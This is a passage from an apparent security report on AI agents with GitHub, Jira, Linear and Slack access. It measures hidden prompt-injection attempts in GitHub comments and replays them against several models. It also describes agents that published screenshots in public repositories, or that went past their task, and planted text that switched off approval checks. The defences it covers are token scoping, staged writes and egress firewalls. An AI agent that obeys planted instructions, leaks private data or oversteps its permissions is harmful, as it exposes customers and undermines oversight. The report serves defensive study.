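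### Hidden instructions on GitHub

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often anyone tries it. Nakibly and Babo looked for attempts in the HTML comments hidden in the issues, pull requests and comments they had collected. They avoided searching for suspicious phrases because, in an earlier trial of that method, 116 of 123 promising matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

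One language model screened the items with hidden text and flagged 34,448 as possibly addressed to an AI. A stronger model kept 13,141 of these. More than half of those consisted entirely of text from the projects' templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 items individually and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items scanned.

| What the hidden text was for | Items | Share |
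|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an AI writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting or identifying other people's agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

The second model labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but in the hand review, the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found another 11 attacks among items the model had put in a different category. A count based on the model's labels alone would have made attacks look more than twenty times as common as they were.

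Insiders write most hidden text. Owners, members and other established contributors wrote 94% of the messages that coordinate a project's own agents. By contrast, 29 of the 43 attacks came from people with no connection to the project. Another 13 came from repository owners' accounts, including 11 that one account posted in its own repositories as bait for any agent that came to work on them. The remaining attack came from an account that no longer exists. Few of the attackers used throwaway accounts, and where the account still existed, its median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years.

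Some of these people may be security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an attack works, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of security flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, because such services can receive real secrets and a project's maintainers can't tell a researcher's test from a malicious attack.

The attackers chose their targets, so a well-known project with a public triage agent faces a much higher risk than the average of one attack in 3.3 million items. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Twenty-four addressed an agent that the project itself runs, usually a triage agent. In nine cases the text named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the workflow.

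Most of the attackers had a different goal from the one GitLost demonstrated. Nineteen attacks were attempts to steal credentials, as Guan and Microsoft had done in their tests. Sixteen were attempts to make the agent work for the attacker, for example by promoting the attacker's repositories, and eight were attempts to forge the agent's verdict on an issue. Copying another private repository was not among these goals. The study could easily have missed such attempts, though, because it counted only hidden text. It would not have counted Noma's issue, which made its request in visible text.

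The gaps in GH Archive are another reason to treat the 43 attacks as a minimum. The text of these attacks may stay readable for a long time. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still in place, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.

To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models, using imitation tools that recorded each requested action without carrying it out. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast OpenAI model, followed 8 of them at least in part. The other four models, including three recent Claude models, followed none. Luna also followed none when the HTML comments were removed. Small models are a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue, so the most vulnerable model in the test may be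 commonly used for this work.

The test ran each attack once per model and scored only the first response. It also used fixed attack texts, whereas Noma and Microsoft revised theirs until one worked. All four models resisted every attack, which is good evidence that they can resist the attacks now on GitHub but much weaker evidence that they can resist an attacker who keeps adjusting the text. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which stops the attack but also leaves the issue without a label.

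Nakibly and Babo did not test whether any of the attacks had succeeded on the live projects, but Microsoft saw one agent follow planted instructions in a public repository, a copy of a large open-source documentation project. The agent could search files, edit them and open pull requests without supervision. Someone put the instructions in an issue presented as a feature request, and the agent added hidden code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had merged the change, the published page would have sent visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in, to the attacker. The agent needed only permission to propose a change, not access to private data. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which instructions worked before trying them on a real target.

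## Limiting what the agent's credentials allow

A narrower token would have stopped GitLost, because the agent would have had no private file to post, however persuasive the attacker's issue was. GitHub enforces a token's limits on its own servers, so they apply whether the agent uses an MCP server, `gh` or a script it has just written.

### Resources, actions and lifetime

A token's scope determines which resources its holder can use and what the holder can do with them, and its lifetime determines how long that access lasts. GitHub's four main kinds of token differ in scope and lifetime.

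| Token | Resources | Actions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | Everything the user can reach | A few broad scopes | The user's choice, including no expiry |
| Fine-grained personal token | Chosen repositories of one user or organisation | Separate read and write permissions for code, issues and so on | The user's choice, up to any maximum the organisation sets |
| App installation token | Repositories where the organisation has installed the app, or a shorter list | The app's permissions, or a shorter list | One hour |
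| Workflow token | The repository that contains the workflow | Permissions listed in the workflow file | Until the job ends |

Classic tokens offer the least control. Their `repo` scope gives read and write access to code in public and private repositories, and also lets the holder manage webhooks and an organisation's team memberships, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*. The ordinary `gh` login uses the same scopes. None of these scopes gives read-only access to source code, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, so a maintainer who wants an agent to read private code has to let it change that code too.

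The narrower `public_repo` scope covers only public repositories. With it, Acme's triage agent could have labelled issues and posted comments but not opened `acme/billing`. GitHub has no equivalent scope for only private repositories. Such a scope would suit an agent that works on private code and should never post in public.

To create a fine-grained token, a user chooses a resource owner (one user or one organisation), picks repositories, and sets a level of access for each kind of content. Write access always includes read access, according to GitHub, so Acme can't let an agent file issues in `acme/billing` without also letting it read the issues there. The same permissions apply to every repository the token covers, so Acme would need two tokens to read issues in `acme/billing` and write issues only in `acme/app`. An agent that held both tokens could still copy text from the private repository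 to the public one.

A GitHub App can request a new installation token for each job and name the repositories and permissions that the job needs. If the request leaves these out, the token gets everything the organisation granted to the app, according to GitHub. A developer who forgets these two optional fields sees no error, and the job runs with more access than it needs.

The workflow token is also an app installation token. If a workflow lists any permissions, GitHub sets any it leaves out to "none". According to GitHub, most events that this token causes do not start further workflows, so a comment from one agent will not usually trigger another agent.

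A short token lifetime mainly limits the damage from theft. In Guan's attack, Claude Code Security Review posted its own GitHub token in a comment. A token that expires with the job is soon useless to whoever copies it, whereas a classic token with no expiry date keeps working until someone revokes it. A short lifetime doesn't prevent the agent from posting a customer's debt, because that takes only one call.

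### Jira, Linear and Slack

Issue trackers vary in how finely they divide write permissions. The self-hosted version of Jira divides access into broad levels such as READ, WRITE and ADMIN, according to Atlassian's *OAuth 2.0 scopes for incoming links*. WRITE lets an application create, update and delete projects and issues, within the authorising user's own permissions. An agent that only needs to comment would get all of these abilities.

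Linear, another issue tracker, has separate scopes for creating issues and creating comments. Linear's *OAuth 2.0 authentication* tells developers who only need to create comments to use a narrower scope than `write`. But every Linear token also includes `read`, which gives read access to the user's account, and none of the listed scopes is limited to a single team or project. An agent limited to commenting can therefore still post a comment containing anything the user can read.

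Developers don't always use the narrow scopes a service offers. OpenAI's *Linear app with sync* lists `read` and `write` as the permissions the app requests, with creating tickets as the example of a write. A single broad scope is simpler for a product that may add more kinds of write later, but every customer who connects the app has to grant it.

Slack has separate permissions for posting and reading. An app with the `chat:write` scope can post in channels it has joined, and needs `chat:write.public` to post in public channels it hasn't joined ("public" here means open to the company's whole workspace). Reading earlier messages requires other scopes, such as `channels:history`. Channel membership largely determines where an agent can read and post, much as a list of repositories does on GitHub. If someone adds an agent to a channel that includes customers, the agent can post to those customers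 without any change to its token.

### Narrowing access in the tool server

A tool server can restrict an agent further than the agent's token does. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that removes every write tool, even those the configuration lists by name. This mode suits an agent that answers a developer's questions about code, but not a triage agent, which has to post.

For agents that do write, the server groups its tools into toolsets. The default toolsets include `repos`, which contains the tool for creating repositories, so an agent installed only to handle issues can also create a new place to publish. Since December 2025, developers have been able to enable individual tools instead (GitHub, 2025). Acme could give its triage agent only the tools for reading, commenting on and labelling issues.

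Listing the tools an agent may use is safer than listing the ones it may not. According to *Linear MCP server*, LiteLLM's guide to connecting Linear through its gateway software, a blocked name that no longer matches a real tool "fails silently", and the tool it was meant to block stays available. GitHub says that a wrong name in its server's list of permitted tools causes an error and prevents the server from starting. The administrator therefore notices the mistake before the agent runs.

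Since January 2026, GitHub's server has also hidden tools that the token doesn't have permission to use (GitHub, 2026). This shortens the agent's list of tools but doesn't reduce its access, because GitHub would have refused those calls anyway.

GitHub Agentic Workflows can also limit which repositories an agent may read. According to GitHub, the `allowed-repos` setting accepts "current" for the workflow's own repository, "public" for public repositories, or a list of names and patterns. A gateway between the agent and the tool server applies the limit, as GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* describes, so it can block a repository even if the token grants access to it.

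A pattern can easily be too broad. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance uses `myorg/*`, which matches every repository in the organisation, to prevent reads the task doesn't need. The equivalent at Acme, `acme/*`, would stop the agent from reading other organisations' repositories but still let it read `acme/billing`.

After demonstrating the GitHub MCP attack in 2025, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. Their rule blocks any call whose owner or repository differs from that in earlier calls. An agent that starts by reading an issue in `acme/app` can work only in `acme/app` for that session, even if its token covers the whole organisation. In a separate session, the same agent could fix a bug in `acme/billing`. They preferred this to token permissions alone, which they considered too rigid, though their company sold the software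 that enforces the rule.

The rule works only if each call specifies its repository in the expected way, which calls to some tools on GitHub's server don't. The code search tool takes only a search query, which can cover many repositories, and `create_repository` takes a name and an organisation instead of a repository and an owner. A company that adopts the rule would have to block such tools or check them separately. It would also have to clear any notes the agent keeps between sessions, since a summary of a billing thread could otherwise carry over into a session on `acme/app`.

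These restrictions apply only to calls that go through the server or gateway. If the agent also has a command line and a broad token, it can use `gh` to do what the server blocked.

### Why read access matters most

Read and write permissions often look safe when reviewed separately, but together they can let an agent disclose data it has read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the records and might disclose them through another permitted route. The guide therefore advises companies to limit both the data an agent can access and its external effects.

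A disclosure needs data the agent can read and a sink whose readers have no right to it, so an agent that posts publicly can disclose at most what it can read. If Acme removes `acme/billing` from the agent's read access, the agent can't publish an invoice from there in any sink, whereas blocking one sink, such as gists, leaves every other public sink a risk.

An agent can leak anything it can read during a session, not just the data accessible with one token. This includes passwords in the job's environment, files on a developer's laptop, and records from any other connected service. A narrow GitHub token provides little protection if the same agent can search the company's customer database.

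The table below compares three credentials that Acme might give its triage agent. The organisation-wide token is a fine-grained token that can read code and write issues in all of Acme's repositories. The token for `acme/app` is the workflow's own token, with permission to write issues.

| | Developer's `gh` login | Organisation-wide token | Token for `acme/app` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private repositories it can read | All that the developer can open, at Acme and elsewhere | All of Acme's, including `acme/billing` | None |
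| Public places it can post | `acme/app`, other public projects, gists and new public repositories | Issues in any of Acme's public repositories | Issues in `acme/app` |
| Most it could disclose from GitHub | Customers' debts, Acme's private code and the developer's own private projects | Customers' debts and Acme's private code | Nothing private |
| Can the agent trace a complaint to a billing fault? | Yes | Yes | No |

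The organisation-wide token removes access to the gists and the developer's private projects, but it still exposes the invoices, which were the main concern. Only the token for `acme/app` protects the invoices, but it also prevents the agent from doing the extra job the maintainer wanted.

Acme could let the agent do part of that job again by having staff copy the cause of each known fault, without customers' names, into a separate private repository for the agent to read instead of the original. The copy has to be in a separate repository because a GitHub token can't cover some issues in a repository and exclude others, so the agent can read either all the billing threads or none. With this change, the agent might still publish an internal note about a bug, but it could no longer reveal that a customer owes money. Someone would have to keep the copy up to date.

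### Giving the agent its own identity

An agent that uses a developer's login gets all the developer's access, including access its task doesn't need. OpenAI's guide recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the employee using it. When someone asks the agent to do something, the system creates a task token that records the agent, the person and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. The service then independently checks whether to allow the action.

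OpenAI illustrates the purpose of this design with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The company may permit both the supplier and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. The agents in PixelLeak similarly went beyond their task when they created public repositories to finish an ordinary review, although the developers' logins permitted it.

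GitHub's tokens have no field for a task's purpose. A company can approximate this by having a trusted program request a separate app token for each task, listing only the repositories and permissions the task needs. The program has to keep the app's private key away from the agent, because anyone with it can request tokens for everything the app can access.

A separate identity also helps after something goes wrong. Linear lets an agent act as an app instead of as the user who authorised it, and its *OAuth actor authorization* recommends this for agents. Comments then appear under the app's name, and the company can revoke the agent's access without locking out an employee. At Acme, the triage agent's comments appear under the maintainer's name, so an investigator would first have to work out which ones the maintainer wrote. But a separate identity doesn't reduce access by itself, and an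 app with every permission in every repository can still disclose everything in them.

### Public repositories in personal accounts

GitHub lets an organisation's owners stop members from creating public repositories in the organisation. At Acme, this rule would block a new public repository called `acme/pr-assets`, but not one of the same name under a developer's username, because the personal account belongs to the developer. Most of the PixelLeak images were in personal accounts.

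If an agent doesn't name an organisation when it calls the `create_repository` tool on GitHub's MCP server, the tool creates the repository in the personal account. New repositories are private by default, which would prevent some accidents, but an agent might make one public so that reviewers can see its screenshots.

Acme has more control over the token than over the account. A fine-grained token whose resource owner is Acme can't create anything in a developer's personal account. It also can't create gists, because GitHub allows the gist permission only on tokens whose resource owner is the user. If the agents in PixelLeak had used only tokens like this, they could not have put the screenshots in personal repositories.

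The narrower token only helps if the agent can't also use the developer's `gh` login, so the agent should run in a container or under a separate user account on the machine. However, if `gh` can't attach images with a fine-grained token, the agent might put its screenshots on an outside image host instead.

Owners of a GitHub organisation can refuse classic tokens access to its data, require approval for fine-grained ones and set a maximum token lifetime. Refusing classic tokens does not block the ordinary `gh` login, because `gh` signs in as an OAuth app, which GitHub still accepts.

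Companies can also buy employer-managed GitHub accounts that cannot publish anything outside the company. Developers who contribute to open-source projects then need a separate personal account, and an agent on the same laptop may be able to use that login too.

### What a scope can't specify

A scope usually specifies where an agent can write, but not who can read what it writes. If Acme made a private repository public, an agent's token for it would keep working, and anyone on the internet could read the agent's next comment. A scope also can't restrict what a comment contains, so a token that lets the agent post a version number also lets it post how much a customer owes.

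A token's holder may be able to write to repositories that are not on the token's list. In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos describes a test of Airut, a system for giving Claude Code tasks by email and Slack. The agent had an app token for two repositories but opened an issue in a third, which was public. Haulos explains that GitHub lets any authenticated user, including an app, open issues in any public repository.

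The test doesn't establish that the token could post in a stranger's repository, because the third repository belonged to the same organisation, where the app had an organisation-wide installation. Fine-grained personal tokens may be stricter, since they can't yet be used to contribute to outside projects. But GitHub describes this as a missing feature and plans to add it, so a company can't count on the restriction lasting.

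If Haulos is right, limiting an agent's read access matters even more. An agent that has read nothing private has little to disclose, even if it can open issues in any public repository. Haulos also wanted to forbid particular actions, such as opening issues, in repositories where the agent had other work to do. GitHub's app permissions were too coarse for this, so Haulos built a separate filter.

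### The case for broader access

Some useful tasks require access to many repositories. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* lists examples such as updating a shared library everywhere, checking code quality across hundreds of repositories and collecting issues in one place. A fault in one product is often caused by another, as at Acme, so an agent confined to one repository may give a customer a wrong answer. Separate tokens also take effort to manage, and GitHub limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens.

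Much of this work doesn't require one agent to have all the access at once. To update a library in 200 repositories, a company can install one app across the organisation and run 200 jobs, each with an hour-long token for a single repository. The company then manages one app instead of 200 personal tokens. Each job reads private code and writes its changes back to the same repository, whose readers can already see that code. GitHub's guide describes a similar arrangement, in which a central workflow sends jobs to parallel workers.

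An agent that compares repositories or combines their issues needs to read them all in one session. The company can have the agent write its report to a private repository that only people with access to all the sources can read. This lets the agent read widely without giving it a public place to write.

Acme's agent is harder to accommodate because it needs private information to write a public answer. Acme could divide the work between two agents. One would investigate in `acme/billing` and have no access to public sinks. The other would answer customers in `acme/app` and receive from the first only a fault number and the version that fixes the fault. A program between them would have to reject anything else, since unrestricted text from the first agent could contain the customer's debt.

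## Separating the proposal of a write from the write

A program between an agent and the public can also hold the credential for posting. In this arrangement, called a staged write, the agent only proposes a comment or an issue, and the separate program checks the proposal and carries it out. The "safe outputs" in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost demonstration, work this way. When GitHub (2026) opened the product to public preview on 11 June, it listed safe outputs among the main safeguards, along with read-only permissions, a sandbox and a firewall.

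GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes the design in detail, with numbered requirements and error codes. The latest version, 1.29.8 (1 October 2026), is still a working draft, and GitHub's user documentation contradicts it on several points that matter for disclosure.

### From proposal to post

The agent runs in a job whose GitHub token can read but not write. Its tools have names such as `add_comment`, but they belong to a small server that has no access to GitHub's API. When the agent calls one, the server checks the arguments, adds the proposal to a file and reports success, although nothing has appeared on GitHub yet. When the agent finishes, its job uploads the file to the workflow's storage. A separate write job downloads the file, checks every proposal again and posts the ones that pass, using its own token.

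Another job checks the agent's proposed writes before they are made. In GitHub's sample workflow, the agent's job can read code, this detection job has no permissions, and the comment job can write to issues. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the detection job uses an AI model to look for leaked secrets, prompt injection and malicious code. By default, the workflow blocks all proposed writes if the detection job finds a threat or if the check itself fails.

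This arrangement would have limited the attack in which Guan made Claude Code Security Review post its own GitHub token. An agent that uses safe outputs has no write token to leak. It also can't bypass the write job by running `gh` or a script, because those would have the same read-only access. GitHub also lets a team use a separate credential for each type of write, so that the credential for comments can't start other workflows.

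The separation holds only if the agent can't use any other write credential. If a team connects the agent to an MCP server that can post in Slack, those posts bypass the write job. GitHub's *Security Architecture* acknowledges that staging does not protect against wrongly assigned permissions.

### The seven stages

The write job puts each proposal through seven stages in a fixed order, and makes the API call only if the proposal passes the first six.

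| Stage | What the write job does | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schema | Checks that the proposal has the required fields, each of the right type | Refuses the proposal |
| 2. Count limit | Counts the proposals of each type | Refuses every proposal of that type |
| 3. Sanitisation | Looks for risky formatting, commands and mentions | Rewrites the text, and refuses it only if rewriting can't make it safe |
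| 4. Link domains | Compares links and images with the permitted domains | Replaces the address and keeps the rest of the text |
| 5. Target repository | Compares the named repository with the allowlist | Refuses the proposal |
| 6. References | Replaces temporary labels with real issue numbers | Refuses the proposal if it can't find the item |
| 7. API call | Sends the write to GitHub | Reports GitHub's error |

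Stage 6 uses temporary labels because the agent finishes before anything it proposes has a number. If the agent proposes two issues and the second refers to the first, it gives the first a placeholder, which the write job later replaces with the issue's number.

Most of the rewriting at stage 3 limits the effects a text could have once posted, rather than the information it discloses. The job deactivates commands at the start of a comment and mentions of people with no connection to the project. It also removes invisible characters and HTML comments, both of which can hide data from people reading the page. It does not change code blocks, so a customer list inside one would pass through intact.

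Stage 4 filters image links that can send data to an outside server when a reader's browser loads them. According to the specification, this filter runs only if the team has listed permitted domains. *Safe Outputs*, GitHub's user documentation, describes a safer default that permits GitHub's own domains and replaces other addresses with "(redacted)". Any domain the team adds is also allowed in the issue text that the agent reads.

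Count limits protect a project better against spam than against disclosure. A single comment can be up to 65,536 characters long, enough to list names and amounts for about 1,300 of Acme's customers at 50 characters each. A single pull request can change up to 100 files by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. The limits also apply separately to each run. If a workflow runs on every new issue and permits one comment per run, someone who opens 50 issues can get 50 comments.

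### Which places a proposal can reach

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else refused. GitHub uses two kinds to decide whether a workflow may write outside its own repository:

1. If the type of write has its own allowlist, the target must be on it, and the write job ignores the global allowlist.
2. If the type has no allowlist but the workflow has a global one, the target must be on the global one.
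3. If neither exists, the workflow may write only to its own repository.

Matching is exact and case-sensitive, with no wildcards.

Because a type's own list replaces the global list, the global list doesn't set a maximum. In one of GitHub's examples, the global list contains repositories A and B, while the list for new issues contains only C. Comments can go to A or B, but issues can go to C even though it isn't on the global list. A security team that wants a firm maximum has to set it in the write job's token, since GitHub rejects anything the token doesn't cover.

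The specification is inconsistent about the third rule. In a later passage, an empty global list places no restrictions on other repositories. GitHub's user documentation differs further from the specification. According to that page, a type's allowlist accepts patterns such as `org/*`. The specification uses another setting as the global allowlist, but the same page describes that setting as a filter on references such as `owner/repo#456` in the posted text, which doesn't affect where the text goes. GitHub's guide to working across repositories adds that a team can set the target repository to `*`, which lets the agent name any repository.

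A team could therefore write a global list that restricts nothing, or inherit a wildcard that the specification rules out. Naming each repository in full, separately for each type of write, avoids both problems. Testing the result with a harmless proposal to a repository that should be off limits would still be sensible.

GitHub's rule for choosing an issue within a repository is clearer. By default, a comment goes to the issue or pull request that started the workflow. The write job takes the number from GitHub's record of the triggering event and ignores any number the agent supplies. The agent can choose a different issue only if the team sets the comment's target to `*`.

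Some of these protections are recent, so teams on older versions may not have them. GitHub amended the specification on 12 September to include the equivalent rule for labels and issue updates. On 7 August it withdrew a field that let an agent pick an existing comment to update, then restored it the same day, but only for comments on a team-approved list.

### An Acme configuration

Suppose Acme moves its triage agent to Agentic Workflows and keeps the app's manual in a second public repository, `acme/docs`. The agent may answer each complaint with one comment. It may also create up to three issues, in `acme/app` for faults in the app or in `acme/docs` for mistakes in the manual. The agent can still read `acme/billing` through a separate read-only token.

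```yaml
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
  create-issue:
    max: 3
    allowed-repos: [acme/docs]
```

The write job needs a token that covers `acme/app` and `acme/docs`, and the agent never receives it. Labels aren't in the configuration, so GitHub blocks any label the agent tries to add.

A customer reports a wrong total on an invoice. The agent proposes a comment that confirms the fault, names the version that will fix it and links to an article on another website. The proposal has the required text field and is the only comment, so it passes the first two stages. Sanitisation changes nothing. If GitHub's documented default applies, the link filter replaces the article's address with "(redacted)". The comment names no other repository and has no temporary labels, so the write job posts it on the customer's issue in `acme/app`.

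**A proposal over the limit.** Another customer describes four faults, and the agent proposes four issues. The write job rejects all four instead of opening the first three, because GitHub wants to avoid leaving a task half done. Comments and issues have separate limits, so the write job can still post the agent's comment, even if it tells the customer that Acme has opened four issues. To prevent this, the agent can mark the comment as dependent on the issues, and the write job then posts it only if it has opened them.

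**A proposal for another repository.** The agent traces a complaint to `acme/billing` and proposes an issue there with the details. The write job rejects the proposal at stage 5 because `acme/billing` is not on the list. It would also reject `acme/Docs` because of the capital letter.

The last refusal may be the wrong result for Acme. It keeps the details out of a private repository, although the same details would have passed in a public comment on `acme/app`, because the allowlist checks the repository's name but not who can read it.

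### Places the author didn't choose

If an author leaves out the `safe-outputs` section because the agent only needs to read, the workflow automatically gets permission to open one issue, according to GitHub. In a public repository, this gives the agent a public sink that the author never asked for. The author has to write `create-issue: false` to remove this permission.

Failure reports are another sink. By default, GitHub opens an issue when a run fails. It leaves out raw logs because they may contain secrets, but the issue can include a short reason that the agent wrote. GitHub removes the secrets it recognises from this text, but it is unlikely to recognise a customer's name as a secret. Acme can use the `failure-issue-repo` setting to send these reports to a private repository.

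A refused proposal can still disclose information. When a workflow exceeds a count limit, GitHub requires the error message to list the titles or summaries of the refused proposals. Anyone who can read a public repository can also read its workflow logs, so if one of Acme's four refused issues had a customer's name in the title, the name could appear there. The file of proposals may be exposed too, since GitHub normally lets signed-in users who can read a repository download files that its workflows store.

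### Previews and approvals

GitHub calls its preview setting "staged mode", which is confusing because every safe output is a staged write. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the write job in this mode posts nothing and instead puts the full text of each proposal on the run's summary page, along with details such as labels and the target issue. A team can run a new workflow on real events, read the results and adjust the instructions before anything goes out. It can also preview one type of write while others go ahead as usual. Teams that test with private data should use a private repository, because readers of a public one may be able to open the summary page.

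Once the team turns staged mode off, the agent writes new text on its next run, so reviewing a preview doesn't amount to approving what the agent later writes. According to GitHub, a team can approve individual runs by attaching the write job to a protected environment with required reviewers. The job then can't use its credentials until one of them approves it. The reviewer is approving a job, though, so the team has to make sure the reviewer reads the proposed text.

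In the specification, GitHub argues that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. This objection is fair for a project that receives hundreds of issues a day, but weaker for an agent that reads billing records and answers a few customers. For that agent, the harm from one bad comment could outweigh the effort of a year of approvals.

Some features that sound like approval take effect only after the text is public. GitHub opens an agent's pull requests as drafts by default, which lets maintainers review the code before merging it, but anyone can read a draft in a public repository immediately. The specification also describes a warning mode for the detection job, in which a suspicious comment is still posted with a prominent caution. The caution might stop someone from following a malicious link, but it doesn't prevent the comment from disclosing private information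 such as a customer's debt.

If the detection job blocks a proposal, someone with the admin or maintain role can override the block by replaying the saved output from that run. This is useful after a false alarm, but whoever does it should read the proposal first.

### Footers and logs

Safe outputs would let Acme distinguish the triage agent's comments from the maintainer's. By default, they add a footer that marks the text as AI-generated and links to the run that produced it. GitHub also puts a hidden marker with the workflow's name in each item a workflow creates. Acme could search its organisation for that marker to find what each workflow has posted. The companies in the PixelLeak report had no equivalent way to find their agents' screenshots.

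The file of proposals shows what the agent requested, including anything the write job rejected. GitHub also logs network destinations at the firewall, requests to the model, and tool calls at the gateway in front of the MCP servers. After a leak, an investigator could follow the footer's link to the run and trace which billing thread the agent had read, so Acme would know sooner which customers to contact.

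### The same separation in other services

Safe outputs can also write to Jira, Linear and Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. The agent doesn't see the Jira or Linear credentials, but a team has more control over where the agent writes in Linear. For a Linear comment, the team sets the issue in the configuration. In Jira, the agent supplies the issue's key, and the only settings GitHub lists for each type of write are a count limit and a preview option. The agent could therefore comment on any issue the token's Jira account can reach, which could include issues that customers can read unless the account has narrow permissions.

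For other services, a team can write its own job, such as GitHub's example of one that sends a Slack message. The team also has to write the job's preview behaviour. If it leaves this out, a test run in staged mode will send a real message.

A person can replace the write job, as when an employee approves each reply in OpenAI's customer-service example. A draft email stays in the company until someone sends it, whereas a draft pull request in a public repository is already public. The employee still has to notice if a reply contains another customer's details.

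GitHub uses a similar broker for the key to the AI model. A proxy holds the key and forwards the agent's requests, so the key never enters the agent's container. But GitHub warns teams not to rely on the proxy to authenticate code that is already running in the container. An attacker who controls that code can't copy the key but may still be able to use it through the proxy. Likewise, separating write credentials from the agent prevents it from giving them away, but a hijacked agent can still request any write that the configuration permits.

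Safe outputs would have blocked the workaround in PixelLeak, because none of the built-in types creates a repository or a gist, and uploaded images stay in the workflow's own repository. But GitHub designed safe outputs for workflows that run in GitHub Actions, and an agent on a developer's laptop has no separate write job.

### What still gets through

GitHub lists the risks that remain after its safeguards. These are the ones that bear most on disclosure:

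| Threat | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The agent posts plausible but inappropriate content within its limits |
| Tampering with the configuration | Someone who controls the source repository rewrites the workflow |
| Leaked credentials | A new or disguised type of secret escapes detection |
| Writes to other repositories | A badly chosen allowlist permits the wrong target |
| Misleading Git settings in the agent's workspace | The write job pushes content from a directory the agent prepared |
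| Private data in public places | A team turns off the default protection, or private text reaches a public log |

Git settings pose a risk because the write job for a pull request has to take code from a workspace that the agent was free to change. GitHub added rules for this threat on 23 September. They limit what the job may read while it looks for the right directory and require it to check the target before pushing. A comment is easier to isolate because it is a few fields of text.

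Acme's main risk is a comment that names a customer and says how much they owe. Such a comment passes all seven stages because it has the required field, stays within the limit, contains no links and is posted on the issue that started the workflow. The detection job is unlikely to stop it by default, because a debt is neither a credential nor malicious code. The comment in GitLost was posted in much the same way. GitHub's newer guard against flows from private to public repositories addresses this gap by checking where the data came from.

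Acme could also stop letting the agent write the comment. A custom write job could sit between Acme's private and public work and let through only a fault number and a version number. The job would check both against a list of real faults and releases, then insert them into a fixed sentence. Without that check, an attacker could have the agent submit the amount a customer owes as a fault number. Under this design, customers would get stiffer replies, and a person would have to answer any complaint that didn't match a known fault.

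## Restricting network destinations

GitHub's write job controls what an agent posts through GitHub, but an agent with a command line can also send data directly to other servers. A token's scope doesn't restrict that traffic. GitHub explains that everything in an ordinary Actions job runs in the same trust domain, so a misled agent can read the job's secrets and contact any host. Egress controls limit which servers the agent's programs can reach.

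### How a request leaves the sandbox

Most egress controls put the agent in a container or sandbox whose only way out is a proxy, a program that receives network requests and forwards the permitted ones. GitHub published the design of its workflow firewall, in which a request to `api.github.com` takes this route:

1. A program in the agent's container tries to open an encrypted connection to GitHub.
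2. Routing rules in the container redirect the connection to a proxy in a second container.
3. The proxy reads the server's name, which programs send unencrypted at the start of an HTTPS connection, and looks for it on an allowlist.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens a tunnel, and the program and GitHub exchange encrypted data that the proxy can't read. If it isn't, the proxy returns an error and logs the attempt.

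A second set of rules, on the host machine, drops any outbound traffic that bypasses the proxy. If the proxy crashes, the agent loses its connection and stays contained.

Before connecting to a server, a program has to look up its numerical address through DNS, the internet's directory of names, and this lookup can also leak data. AWS's *Amazon Network Firewall Proxy Developer Guide* defines DNS exfiltration as encoding data into the queries. GitHub's firewall allows queries only to chosen DNS servers, by default Google's, which stops the agent from querying an attacker's server directly. But a public DNS server normally passes a query for an unfamiliar name to whoever runs that domain, so an attacker who runs the domain could still receive a secret encoded in the name. Claude Code's sandbox prevents this. According to Anthropic, its commands have no direct route to the network, and its proxy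 looks up a name only after finding it on the allowlist.

A permitted domain name can also resolve to an internal address, such as the one from which a cloud machine fetches its credentials. Anthropic's proxy and the one in OpenAI's Codex both refuse names that resolve to such addresses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* acknowledges that Codex's check reduces this risk without eliminating it, because an attacker who controls a name can change its address after the check.

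### Why the rule has to sit outside the agent

Programs usually get their proxy settings from environment variables, which any program can ignore. Claude Code's sandbox sets these variables, but on Linux it also runs each command in a separate network namespace with no outside connection, so a command that ignores the proxy can't connect. GitHub's firewall redirects web traffic regardless of a program's settings, and GitHub says the setup process drops its permission to change the routing rules before it launches the agent.

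An agent might also start a new container with its own network access. GitHub's firewall rewrites the command so that the new container joins the restricted network. If the agent bypasses this rewriting, the rules on the host still apply. An attacker with full control of the host could delete those rules, but GitHub accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read the job's secrets.

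Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed eight coding agents in *Takedown* and found that planted text could bypass approval when an agent itself controlled whether approval was required. They did not name the agents because vendors were still dealing with the reports. One agent kept its approval setting in a project file it could edit, so planted text could make it switch off approval and then run any command. In another, the model's own answer stated whether a command needed approval, and planted text could change that answer.

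### What the vendors switch on

The table lists the defaults and main options in the vendors' documentation, most of it from June to October 2026. HTTP methods are types of web request. GET, HEAD and OPTIONS fetch information, while others, such as POST, send or change it.

| Product | Network by default | Ready-made domain lists | Limits on HTTP methods | Covers MCP servers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
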